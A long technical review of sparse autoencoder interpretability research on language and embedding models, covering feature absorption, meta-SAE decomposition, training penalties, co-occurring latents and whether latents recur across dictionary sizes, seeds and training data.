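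On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 of 32 to 80, Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and better than TopK. It also reconstructed the activations better than both. Its main drawback is dead latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. To reduce them, the researchers periodically move dead children to parents with large errors. In a test with four layers, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero, while one layer had 8% without it. They still report more dead latents than in other autoencoders and suggest that a less rigid rule might help.

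### A constraint across the batch

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes absorption to how L1 and TopK are applied to each input separately, so neither penalizes a parent latent for behaving inconsistently across inputs.

Their method adds a term that looks at a whole batch. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and applies this penalty:

penalty = cos²(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

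Here ‖zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over the batch, and the penalty is zero if the cosine is negative. In a batch of 100 inputs with the same parent and child as before, the two values of ‖zᵢ‖ add up to √20 + √5 = 6.7 when the latents are separate and √15 + √10 = 7.0 after absorption, whereas the ordinary L1 total falls from 25 to 22. The cosine makes the difference larger because it is 0 for the separate latents and 0.71 after absorption, so the penalty rises from 0 to 3.5.

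Without the cosine, the sum of the lengths would not resist small amounts of absorption. In this example, it falls until the child has taken over about 37% of the parent's signal, and then rises. Jin and colleagues found that 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs they checked from their trained autoencoders were past their own turning point. The turning point is about 10% at the median ratio they report between the parent's and the child's squared activations.

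The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five training runs per method. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The overlap column gives the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. The output score compares the language model's predictions before and after the reconstruction replaces its activations, and 1 means no change.

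| Method | Absorption | Overlap | Output score | Automated interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.9597 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.9628 | 0.931 |

C2R cuts absorption by about two thirds compared with BatchTopK, and its output score is slightly higher. Jin and colleagues rank C2R first among the methods that preserve reconstruction, a group from which they exclude Matryoshka. The exclusion seems harsh, because Matryoshka has the least absorption by a clear margin and its predictions diverge from the original model's by only about 6% more than BatchTopK's. C2R's advantage over OrtSAE on absorption is also within the spread between runs.

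Comparing every pair of latents would be slow, so the method searches within random groups of 8,192 latents and applies the penalty only every fifth training step. Jin and colleagues describe the extra training time as negligible. The penalty has to be moderate, because reconstruction began to suffer when they doubled its weight. They acknowledge that the penalty may suppress latents for distinct concepts with similar directions. These could include real parent and child concepts, if the language model represents "labrador" partly with the direction for "dog".

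The four methods have nearly identical interpretability scores, although absorption differs by a factor of five. If a latent fails to fire on only a few S-words, like "short", a description such as "words that start with S" still predicts its activity well on almost any sample of text.

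## The Einstein latent and the test of decomposability

A latent's decoder direction might reveal what the latent has absorbed, even if its explanation can't. If a latent for one word has absorbed the direction for "starts with S", its decoder direction should be partly expressible in terms of directions that other latents share. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general test in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they argue that small autoencoder dictionaries are incomplete and large ones aren't atomic.

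### An autoencoder for decoder directions

Their test for atomicity is the meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder that trains on the decoder directions of the first. It never sees text or activations. Leask and colleagues started with an autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small that has 49,152 latents, which gave them 49,152 training vectors of 768 numbers each. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each vector from a dictionary of only 2,304 "meta-latents":

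dᵢ ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, b is an offset, the m's are the directions of the meta-latents, and the w's are non-negative weights. On average, only four of the weights are above zero. Since there are 21 latents for every meta-latent, the meta-SAE can't store each latent's direction separately and has to find directions that many latents share.

One of the 49,152 latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE breaks its direction down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A rugby latent breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, actions, Ireland, and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. We would expect the meta-latents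 for words starting with E and R if absorption had occurred.

GPT-4o-mini named these components by describing each meta-latent after reading about the latents that use it. To check the descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the components of one latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong candidates were random latents, so one good component, such as "science", would often be enough to identify the Einstein latent. The test therefore shows that the components are relevant, but not that the list is complete.

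The meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from complete. The rest could be specific to each latent, or it could consist of further components that didn't fit into the meta-SAE's 2,304 entries. Still, 55% is much more than chance would produce, so the latents do share a lot of structure. In 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector, and training the meta-SAE on random vectors wouldn't raise that by much.

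Many meta-latents closely match latents in an ordinary autoencoder with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from an ordinary autoencoder and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. So the Einstein latent in the large dictionary is roughly a combination of latents that a small dictionary would learn on its own.

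Variance explained can also be used to compare training methods. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies it to the nested dictionaries described earlier. At the largest dictionary size, meta-SAEs explain 55% of the variance of BatchTopK directions but only 42% of the variance of Matryoshka directions, and the gap widens as dictionaries grow. These meta-SAEs have a quarter as many latents as the dictionaries they decompose, compared with about a twentieth in the Einstein experiment, so the 55% found in both studies doesn't indicate equal decomposability.

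### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

The other method, stitching, adds latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues call a latent a novel latent if adding it lowers the error, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction now counts it twice.

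Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort the latents by their highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the small dictionary. For GPT-2 small, a latent counts as novel if this similarity is below 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B, they had to lower the threshold to 0.4, a value they chose after looking at the data.

When the dictionary for GPT-2 small grows from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the latents in the larger dictionary (43%) are novel. Adding all of them to the smaller dictionary reduces its error by almost 10%, which is roughly half of the difference in error between the two autoencoders. One novel latent responds to "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent fires, the small autoencoder's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the large one's is 0.29 higher.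 Variation between training runs can't account for most of the novel latents, because 94% of latents have a counterpart above the similarity threshold when the two dictionaries are the same size.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the small dictionary, so Leask and colleagues link each one to all the small-dictionary latents it resembles and swap whole groups of linked latents at once. These swaps almost always lower L0, since the large dictionary describes the same information with fewer active latents. In ordinary feature splitting, one small-dictionary latent is linked to several large-dictionary ones. But some large-dictionary latents each resemble several small-dictionary ones, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

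Making a dictionary larger therefore both fills gaps and creates compounds. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and recommend trying several for each task. When they used the best single latent to classify text, the dictionary size that worked best varied between datasets. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are compatible with the atoms that Peng and colleagues believe in, provided that ordinary autoencoders fail to recover them.

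### When a sum is not a compound

Any vector can be written as a sum, so a decomposition does not by itself show that a latent is compound. Take perpendicular unit vectors for red and triangle, and write P for the direction of "red triangle" and Q for "red but not triangle":

P = (red + triangle)/√2

Q = (red − triangle)/√2

red = (P + Q)/√2

Arithmetically, red can be written as a combination of P and Q, just as P can be written as a combination of red and triangle. The meta-SAE uses red as the component because red recurs in the directions for red squares and red circles, which makes it a good use of one of the dictionary's limited entries. This is a reasonable way to choose components, but it is based on how well they compress the directions.

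The result also depends on the size of the second dictionary. Suppose the first dictionary has the twelve latents for coloured shapes. A meta-SAE with twelve entries can give each latent its own entry, so every latent looks atomic. With seven entries and two active at a time, it learns the four colours and three shapes. With four entries and one active at a time, it might learn one entry per colour, each mixed with a little of every shape, and capture two thirds of each direction's squared length. Someone who saw only the last result would conclude that red triangles are mostly a kind of red. Leask and colleagues chose a size at which the components of the Einstein latent are easy to recognise, and a different size would probably produce different components.

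To understand the language model, we need to know whether it uses the components. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which its own computations use. A later layer might respond to the whole Einstein direction and retrieve facts about him without using the part he shares with other Germans. Another part of the model might use only the German component, for example to predict a nationality. Both could happen in the same model, in which case "Einstein" would be atomic for one computation and compound for the other.

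An intervention could help to settle this. If removing the German component from the activation on "Einstein" changed the model's predictions about his nationality but not about his physics, the model would be using that component separately. In the spelling experiments on Gemma, the latent for "short" lost its effect on the answer once the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction, so at least some components inside single-word latents affect the model's output. But Leask and colleagues' evidence for the components of Einstein is geometric and descriptive.

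The forum post *Exploring decomposability of SAE features* tried to test decomposition through behaviour. It used ChatGPT to split the descriptions of latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B into five components each and to write three sentences for each component. About 35% of the latents fired across all five components, and about a third didn't fire at all. Some of the failures came from the method, since ChatGPT would describe curly braces in words instead of typing them. Other latents were narrower than their descriptions. One described as covering Danish history and politics fired mostly on war, especially the German occupation.

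However, a compound latent should fire only when its components occur together. A red-triangle latent stays off for a red square, and an Einstein latent should not fire on every German. The post is a useful check on descriptions, but it measures how broad a latent is, not whether its concept has parts.

### Decomposability as a training penalty

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses the meta-SAE during training to discourage compound latents. The main autoencoder and a small meta-SAE train together. For each latent, the penalty depends on how well the meta-SAE rebuilds its decoder direction, with d̂ᵢ as the rebuilt version:

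pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

loss = usual loss + λ × average of pᵢ over all latents

With σ² = 1, a direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly has a penalty of 1. For a unit-length direction, the penalty falls to 0.64 if 45% of its squared length is not rebuilt, and to 0.37 if none of it is. Training alternates between ten steps for the main autoencoder, with the meta-SAE frozen, and five steps that fit the meta-SAE to the new directions. The main autoencoder's latents are therefore repeatedly pushed away from directions the meta-SAE has learned to rebuild.

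OrtSAE also pushes decoder directions apart, but it compares them in pairs. The new penalty can detect a direction that is the sum of several others but not very close to any one of them. For instance, an equal mixture of four perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.5 with each.

Levinson tested the method on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and an L0 of 64. The first measure of success was the mean absolute phi, the average strength of the correlation between two latents' firings over all 209 million pairs. The second was fuzzing, in which a judge model uses a latent's explanation to tell real examples from altered ones.

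| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute phi | 0.00227 | 0.00210 | −7.5% |
| Mean fuzzing score (−1 to 1, chance is 0) | 0.230 | 0.248 | +7.6% |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.097 | 0.106 | +9.3% |
| Increase in the language model's prediction loss | 2.5% | 3.1% | +0.6 points |

The last row gives the damage to GPT-2's predictions when reconstructions replace its activations. The extra 0.6 percentage points make the damage about a quarter larger.

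The gains are less secure than they look from the percentages. If the fuzzing score is a rescaled accuracy, the judge's accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 62.4%. Only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their closest match in the ordinary dictionary. The phi result depends heavily on the baseline. Levinson also trained four other ordinary autoencoders to measure the variation between runs, and their mean absolute phi was about 0.00215. Compared with those, the reduction is only about 2%. That is still larger than the spread among the four runs, but the penalised autoencoder was also the best of nine settings on this measure.

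The effect also reverses when the penalty is too strong. At λ = 0.1 and 0.3, phi fell by 1.5% to 7.5%, but at λ = 1 it rose by 2.6% to 3.8%. This contradicts Levinson's statement that the effect grows steadily with λ. Levinson suggests that a strong penalty forces directions apart even when they share something real, which seems plausible for concepts like "dog" and "labrador".

I would be wary of mean phi as a measure of atomicity for another reason, which the coloured drawings illustrate.

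The seven atomic latents have a mean absolute phi of 0.17, because two colours never occur together and neither do two shapes. The twelve compound latents have a mean of 0.09. The compound dictionary therefore scores better on phi, although the training penalty works against it. Absorption also lowers phi, as in the earlier example with a parent and a child concept.

### Firing rates, dead latents and specialisation

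Levinson considers several other explanations for the results, including that the penalty merely changed how often latents fire. Levinson answers that phi corrects for firing rates and that both autoencoders have the same L0. The correction is incomplete, because the lowest possible phi is closer to zero for rarer latents. About 76% of the pairs have a negative phi, so a shift in firing rates could move the average even with L0 fixed. But Levinson also reports that the two distributions of firing rates look alike and that the drop comes from pairs with a positive phi, which makes this explanation less likely.

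Dead latents would also lower the average, since they correlate with nothing. But they don't explain the difference here, because the penalised autoencoder has no dead latents and the ordinary one has two.

Specialisation is harder to dismiss, because a latent that covers a narrower range of cases is easier to explain even if it is no more atomic. Levinson argues that if the separation is real, one latent from the ordinary dictionary should fire alongside several distinct latents from the new one. For example, the ordinary dictionary has one latent for "too", while the new one has separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". A latent for "let" similarly splits into three, for invitations ("let's go"), transitions ("let me now turn to") and permission.

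Ordinary feature splitting would produce the same pattern, so these cases don't distinguish atomisation from specialisation. The new latents aren't consistently easier to explain either. The original "too" latent has a fuzzing score of 0.73, and its successors score 0.68 and 0.17.

Some of the separations are also less clean than they look. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary latent for "cookies" covers both baking and web browsers. Its phi is 0.741 with a new latent for food and 0.875 with a new latent for web privacy. Since phi is a correlation, two such values, r and s, set a minimum for the phi between the two new latents:

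minimum = rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

This gives a phi of 0.32. Two latents that never fired together would have a phi slightly below zero, so the food and web latents must often fire on the same tokens. The same calculation gives at least 0.14 for the two "too" latents. The values for "let" are compatible with a clean separation.

The other results on Gemma 2 9B are weaker than those on GPT-2 large, and Levinson calls them "directional". The autoencoders, with 65,536 latents, had not finished training, and the changes in phi were small and mixed. Fuzzing scores rose clearly in only one of six settings, by 8.6%, although that setting had also done best on GPT-2. After further training, the penalty raised the damage to Gemma's predictions from 2.2% to 2.5%. Unmodified Gemma's prediction loss was 7.12, about twice that of GPT-2 large. This is strange for a much stronger model and may point to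 a problem with the evaluation.

Levinson did not vary the size of the meta-SAE. Since that size determines which directions count as decomposable, it may matter as much as the strength of the penalty.

### Latents that fire together

Compounds can also appear as groups of latents that fire together and jointly represent something that none of them represents alone. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in autoencoders for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of latents by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This ignores tokens on which neither fires. The similarity is 0.33 for the strongly linked pair in the first section, which fires together on 5,000 tokens, and 0.005 for the unrelated pair. They then removed weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents.

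Most latents were not grouped with any others. One group, in layer 12 of Gemma, contains latents that fire on the word "of" in phrases about quantities. One of them fires on all of these phrases, and others mark "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" latents fire together, the phrase tends to have a meaning between the two, closer to "many of" if the "some of" latent is stronger and closer to "almost all of" if the "all of" latent is stronger.

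A group of latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small contains one for each day of the week and an eighth that looks like a second latent for Tuesday. The eighth latent, in combination with the other seven, marks days written without a preceding space. Its strongest examples and the tokens it promotes would not reveal this role, so an explanation of the latent would be wrong unless it also took the other seven into account.

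Not every group of co-occurring latents reflects composition. Five latents in GPT-2 small respond to different uses of "how", and several of them fire at once when a phrase could be read as either a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture expresses uncertainty about the meaning. One of them, in a comment on the forum post *Broken Latents*, proposed using the shape of a group to distinguish composition from uncertainty. Composition would often produce a central latent linked to all the others, as with the days of the week. The same comment gives a counterexample, a group that seems to encode a character's position in a web address but has no central latent.

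The groups become smaller and rarer as dictionaries grow. Latents that fire independently are easier to interpret one at a time, but a wide dictionary can also learn a latent for "red circle", so that "red" and "circle" no longer fire together. Clarke and colleagues consider this explanation plausible. They also point out that a small dictionary has to combine latents whether or not the language model does. Five latents can cover about ten positions in a web address only in combination, while a larger dictionary could give each position its own latent. With activity, as with decoder geometry, how compound the latents look therefore depends partly on how many of them the researcher allowed.

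## Matching latents across sizes, seeds and training data

If atomic features are properties of the language model, they shouldn't depend on how a researcher trains the autoencoder. A latent that represents an atomic feature should reappear with a larger dictionary, a new random seed or different training text, while an arbitrary blend of features is less likely to. Recurrence therefore seems a convenient test of atomicity, because it requires neither written explanations nor a list of known concepts.

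A latent can recur across autoencoders without being atomic, if the same training pressures produce it every time. For example, autoencoders with twelve latents, only one of which can be active for each coloured drawing, will keep learning "red triangle". An atom can also exist in the model and fail to recur as a latent, if autoencoders can miss it in several equally good ways.

### The recovery principle

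Peng and colleagues start from a postulate about the model. Every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K atoms, each with a fixed direction a and a non-negative strength z:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

The total number of atoms, M, can be far larger than the number of dimensions. Their directions must differ enough that no vector can be described in two ways with K or fewer atoms.

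The theorem in the first section, by which the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one, covers dictionaries that describe every input exactly. Real autoencoders are inexact and probably much smaller than M, so Peng and colleagues prove a further result, which they call the recovery principle. It says that a dictionary of m latents with close to the lowest possible error recovers the most common atoms. An atom present on a share p of inputs is guaranteed a latent if

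p ≥ C × T(m)

Here T(m) is the total share of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. A larger dictionary leaves out less, so T(m) falls and rarer atoms qualify, while those that already qualified still do.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the number of latents. A dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover 64 times an unknown constant, and one of 131,072 latents is guaranteed to recover 362 times the same constant. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their simulated autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

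The principle also needs two assumptions. First, whenever one atom is present, every other atom must have some minimum chance of being absent, because two atoms that always appear together can't be separated. Second, the dictionary must use the true K as its sparsity budget, however large the dictionary is.

Nested concepts violate the assumption about co-occurrence, because "dog" is never absent when "labrador" is present. A separate theorem covers families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that each of the three concepts has a latent that fires when the concept is present, but it doesn't determine the latents' directions. For example, the labrador latent can lose some of the dog direction if the dog latent fires more strongly on labradors to compensate.

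Absorption is the opposite trade. The theorem excludes it by assuming that a child is sometimes much stronger than its parent, in which case absorption would require the parent's latent to have a negative activation. The exclusion depends heavily on this assumption, which fails in the simplest toy models of absorption. In those models, parent and child always have equal strength, so the parent's latent can fall to zero.

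### Testing the predictions on text embeddings

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions: many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one, dictionaries trained on different data should share latents, and sufficiently large dictionaries should recover both parents and children.

They tested these on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, so each training example is a text rather than a token. They embedded about 90 million texts and trained TopK autoencoders in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, raising k from 32 to 128 as the size increased.

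One way to match two dictionaries is to link every pair of decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, then pick the largest set of links that uses no latent twice. Repeating this for each larger dictionary identifies the persistent latents, which are those that have a partner every time.

In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had partners at all five larger sizes. Common latents were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts, though this link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as the small ones, plus a long tail of narrow ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that enlarging a dictionary only splits latents.

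However, a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for matching atoms. It corresponds to an angle of about 46°, at which projecting one direction onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. The direction for "red triangle" is 45° from the direction for "red", so a latent for "red" in the small dictionary could be matched to a latent for the compound.

Comparing firing patterns is less likely to produce false matches. In the coloured drawings, the activations of the red latent and the red-triangle latent correlate at only 0.52. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of 0.7 between activations instead, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. These are probably the better figures to remember.

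In their simulations, which used artificial data built from known atoms and the correct k, about 94% to 96% of latents persisted when matched by firing pattern, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. Far fewer persisted on the real embeddings. The simulated dictionaries were much smaller, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the theory describes only part of what the real autoencoders learn.

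To test the prediction about training data, the researchers trained separate autoencoders with 16,384 latents on all the data, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the remaining datasets and two random groups of datasets. Any two autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Principal components overlapped by at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Under a stricter rule, which discards a match if either latent has another possible match, the autoencoders still shared 25% to 57%.

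This shows that not every method produces this overlap when applied to similar data. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since they must all be perpendicular and can rotate when the variances change slightly. Cluster centres would be a harder baseline, because they could also recur wherever two datasets cover the same topics.

Peng and colleagues also compared the two embedding models with each other. At a threshold of 0.7, the models' largest dictionaries shared about 11,000 latents (8%), matched by firing pattern. At 0.5, they shared 27,000 (21%).

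### Parents that disappear and return

The prediction about parents and children implies that a broad latent lost to splitting should come back in a larger dictionary. To test this, the researchers used three hierarchies with known answers: the first one or two letters of English words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the single latent and threshold that identified it best on half the data and measured the F1 score on the other half. The average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

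The latent for words that start with "a" disappears and then returns. The table gives the share of test words on which Gemini's best "a" latent fires.

| Latents | k | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of the words that the general "a" latent misses, and their directions contain part of the "a" direction. In the largest dictionary, the general latent works again alongside narrower ones.

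Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are learned directions that combine several atoms. Suppose every pet in the data is a cat or a dog. A dictionary with one latent for these concepts learns mostly "pet", with a little cat and dog mixed in. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn pet, cat and dog separately.

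But the parent may return because of a higher k rather than a larger dictionary. Only the two largest dictionaries were trained with k = 128, and they also have the highest average scores. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same k, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a sparsity limit. This agrees with the finding that low L0 damages latents, but the clearest examples of returning parents therefore don't isolate the effect of dictionary size.

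The molecular account decomposes latents in the opposite direction from the meta-SAE work. Leask and colleagues broke latents from a large dictionary into components resembling those of a small one, whereas Peng and colleagues broke latents from small dictionaries into those of their largest. For example, Peng and colleagues describe a latent that fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films as a blend of narrower latents. Neither decomposition can show which set is atomic, because the researchers chose which dictionary would supply the parts.

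### Why other studies find less agreement

Changing only the random seed should be the easiest test for an atomic feature to pass, since the model and the data stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of latents were shared between two seeds of an autoencoder with 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B. They matched latents across seeds by encoder direction and again by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

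In nine autoencoders for a smaller model, Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose take this as evidence against a universal set of features. They suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* counts, for each latent in one of its 96 GPT-2 autoencoders, how many of the other 95 contain a matching decoder direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a latent has a match in about 75% of them. The study calls a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. It reports two slightly different splits for what seems to be the same setting, one with 52% stable and 10% unstable, the other with 45% and 8%.

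| Study | Source of the vectors | Latents | Directions compared | Shared across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | Decoder | 87% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | Decoder | 54% |
| *Unstable Features* | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, one feedforward layer | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
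| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, one feedforward layer | 131,072 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Agreement falls as dictionaries grow, including in Peng and colleagues' experiments, and their headline figure of about 70% comes from a fairly small dictionary. At 32,768 latents, only 48.5% of the Gemini latents and 38.9% of the Nemotron latents persist, even though they need matches at just two larger sizes to count as persistent.

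Paulo and Belrose read the falling share as a sign that autoencoders diverge with scale. But in the Gemini experiments, the number of shared latents rises from about 3,600 at the smaller size in the table to 17,900 at the larger, even as the share falls. The recovery principle predicts that the set of recovered atoms will grow, but not that it will grow as fast as the dictionary, so a falling share doesn't refute it. The falling share does mean that we have no grounds for counting many of the latents in a large dictionary as recovered atoms.

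The setting may also matter, because an embedding summarises a whole text, while an activation vector inside a language model also has to carry information for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory on the residual stream next. Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is also stricter, because two latents can write similar directions while responding to different inputs. Nobody in these studies ran both rules on the same pair of dictionaries, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the rule.

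The evidence on L0 is the hardest to reconcile with the atomic theory. Peng and colleagues want an L0 large enough to separate parent features from their children, but raising L0 makes latents less reproducible. *Unstable Features* reports that raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable latents from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend.

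Peng and colleagues' control experiments support the same conclusion. The theorem fixes k at the true K for every dictionary size, but the main experiments raise k with size. When they used k = 128 for the 4,096-latent dictionaries as well, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. A small dictionary may need fewer latents per input because it has none for rare concepts, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

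Selecting latents for reproducibility can even favour the wrong ones. In *Unstable Features*, autoencoders with an L1 penalty were the most stable. At an L0 of 62, 81% of their latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at an L0 of 64. The L1 penalty also encourages compounds and absorption, as described earlier. If every run absorbs "starts with S" into its latent for "short", that latent is highly reproducible but not atomic.

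### How a subspace can recur while its axes do not

A latent that fails to recur may still reflect something real. Take four perpendicular unit directions, a, b, c and d. Another run might learn these instead:

(a + b + c + d)/2

(a + b − c − d)/2

(a − b + c − d)/2

(a − b − c + d)/2

These are also perpendicular unit vectors, and they span the same four-dimensional subspace. But none of them has a cosine above 0.5 with any of the originals, so a latent-by-latent comparison finds no matches.

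*Unstable Features* finds signs of this in GPT-2. A simple classifier can predict whether a latent is unstable from its decoder direction alone, with an F1 score of around 0.7, and it works almost as well on autoencoders trained with other seeds. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also account for most of the same variation in another run's unstable latents. So the unstable latents occupy a consistent region of activation space, even though each run divides it differently.

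That region is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the latents use, is 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. For stable latents, it is about 80%. Finding the same broad region twice is much less informative than finding the same plane twice, and it provides little evidence about any particular concept.

The study tests the explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features point in general directions, and the other twenty all lie in one plane. Each input is the sum of eight features. Autoencoders from different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but the latents for the other twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

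Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this. Four evenly spaced directions in a plane always leave every other direction within 45° of one of them, close enough to pass the 0.7 threshold. If each run had spread its latents around the plane, nearly all of them would have matched. Some latents were probably bunched together or pointed partly outside the plane.

The missing features were still present in the data. The researchers took inputs on which exactly one unstable latent fired and added the reconstruction error to that latent's contribution. When the stable latents are accurate, the sum is close to one true feature. Clustering these vectors partly recovered the original twenty directions. The procedure requires knowing how many features to look for, so it isn't practical, but the result shows that atoms can exist even if no autoencoder finds them.

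Unstable latents matter less individually. Removing stable latents from the GPT-2 reconstructions did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset their lower firing rate. The researchers also pooled latents from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new dictionary from them, which explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. But during that training, some latents drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction. More data doesn't eliminate unstable latents, since about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens.

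### Features with more than one dimension

A subspace might also have no correct axes. Some researchers argue that a feature can occupy several dimensions, as when a model arranges the days of the year in a circle. No single direction in the plane would then be the date feature.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why an ordinary autoencoder would split such a feature. Suppose the dates lie on a circle of radius 1 and only one latent may fire at a time. Keeping the error below 0.1 then takes 32 latents, each covering about 11° of the circle. In general, they prove that the number of latents must grow at least as fast as

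(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where d is the number of dimensions of the feature, t its strength, ε the permitted error and k the number of latents that may represent it together. With d = 3 and k = 1, cutting the permitted error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many latents.

This forces splitting only when k is smaller than d. If two latents can fire together, three directions spaced 120° apart can reproduce every point on the circle exactly. Most TopK autoencoders allow dozens of latents per input, so they can do this unless other features take up too many of those latents.

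Dalili and Mahdavi also argue that training with an L1 penalty favors splitting even when there is room. The penalty shrinks each active latent by λ. If d perpendicular latents together reconstruct a point, the remaining error has length λ√d. A single latent pointing directly at the point leaves an error of only λ and needs less total activation, so adding it lowers the loss. This continues until every point on the circle has a latent close by. Dorrell describes the same tendency, with the loss lowest when each ray has its own latent. The proof doesn't cover TopK.

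Their alternative gives each unit a block of several decoder directions. The autoencoder selects whole blocks by their overall strength, and a penalty discourages each block from using more dimensions than it needs. For an isolated feature spread evenly over its subspace, they prove that the best solution uses one block, whose axes can rotate freely. On GPT-2, the block autoencoder explained 98.9% of the variance, compared with 99.3% for TopK, and reduced average absorption from 11.4% to 4.6%. The block design therefore seems useful, but these scores don't establish that GPT-2's features have several dimensions.

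Peng and colleagues think circular structure is compatible with atomic features. They selected twelve month-related latents from their largest Gemini dictionary and found that the activations of these latents alone reproduce the circular arrangement of dates. The circle could therefore come from the way the latents' activations overlap. But feature splitting would also produce twelve latents that each cover part of a circle.

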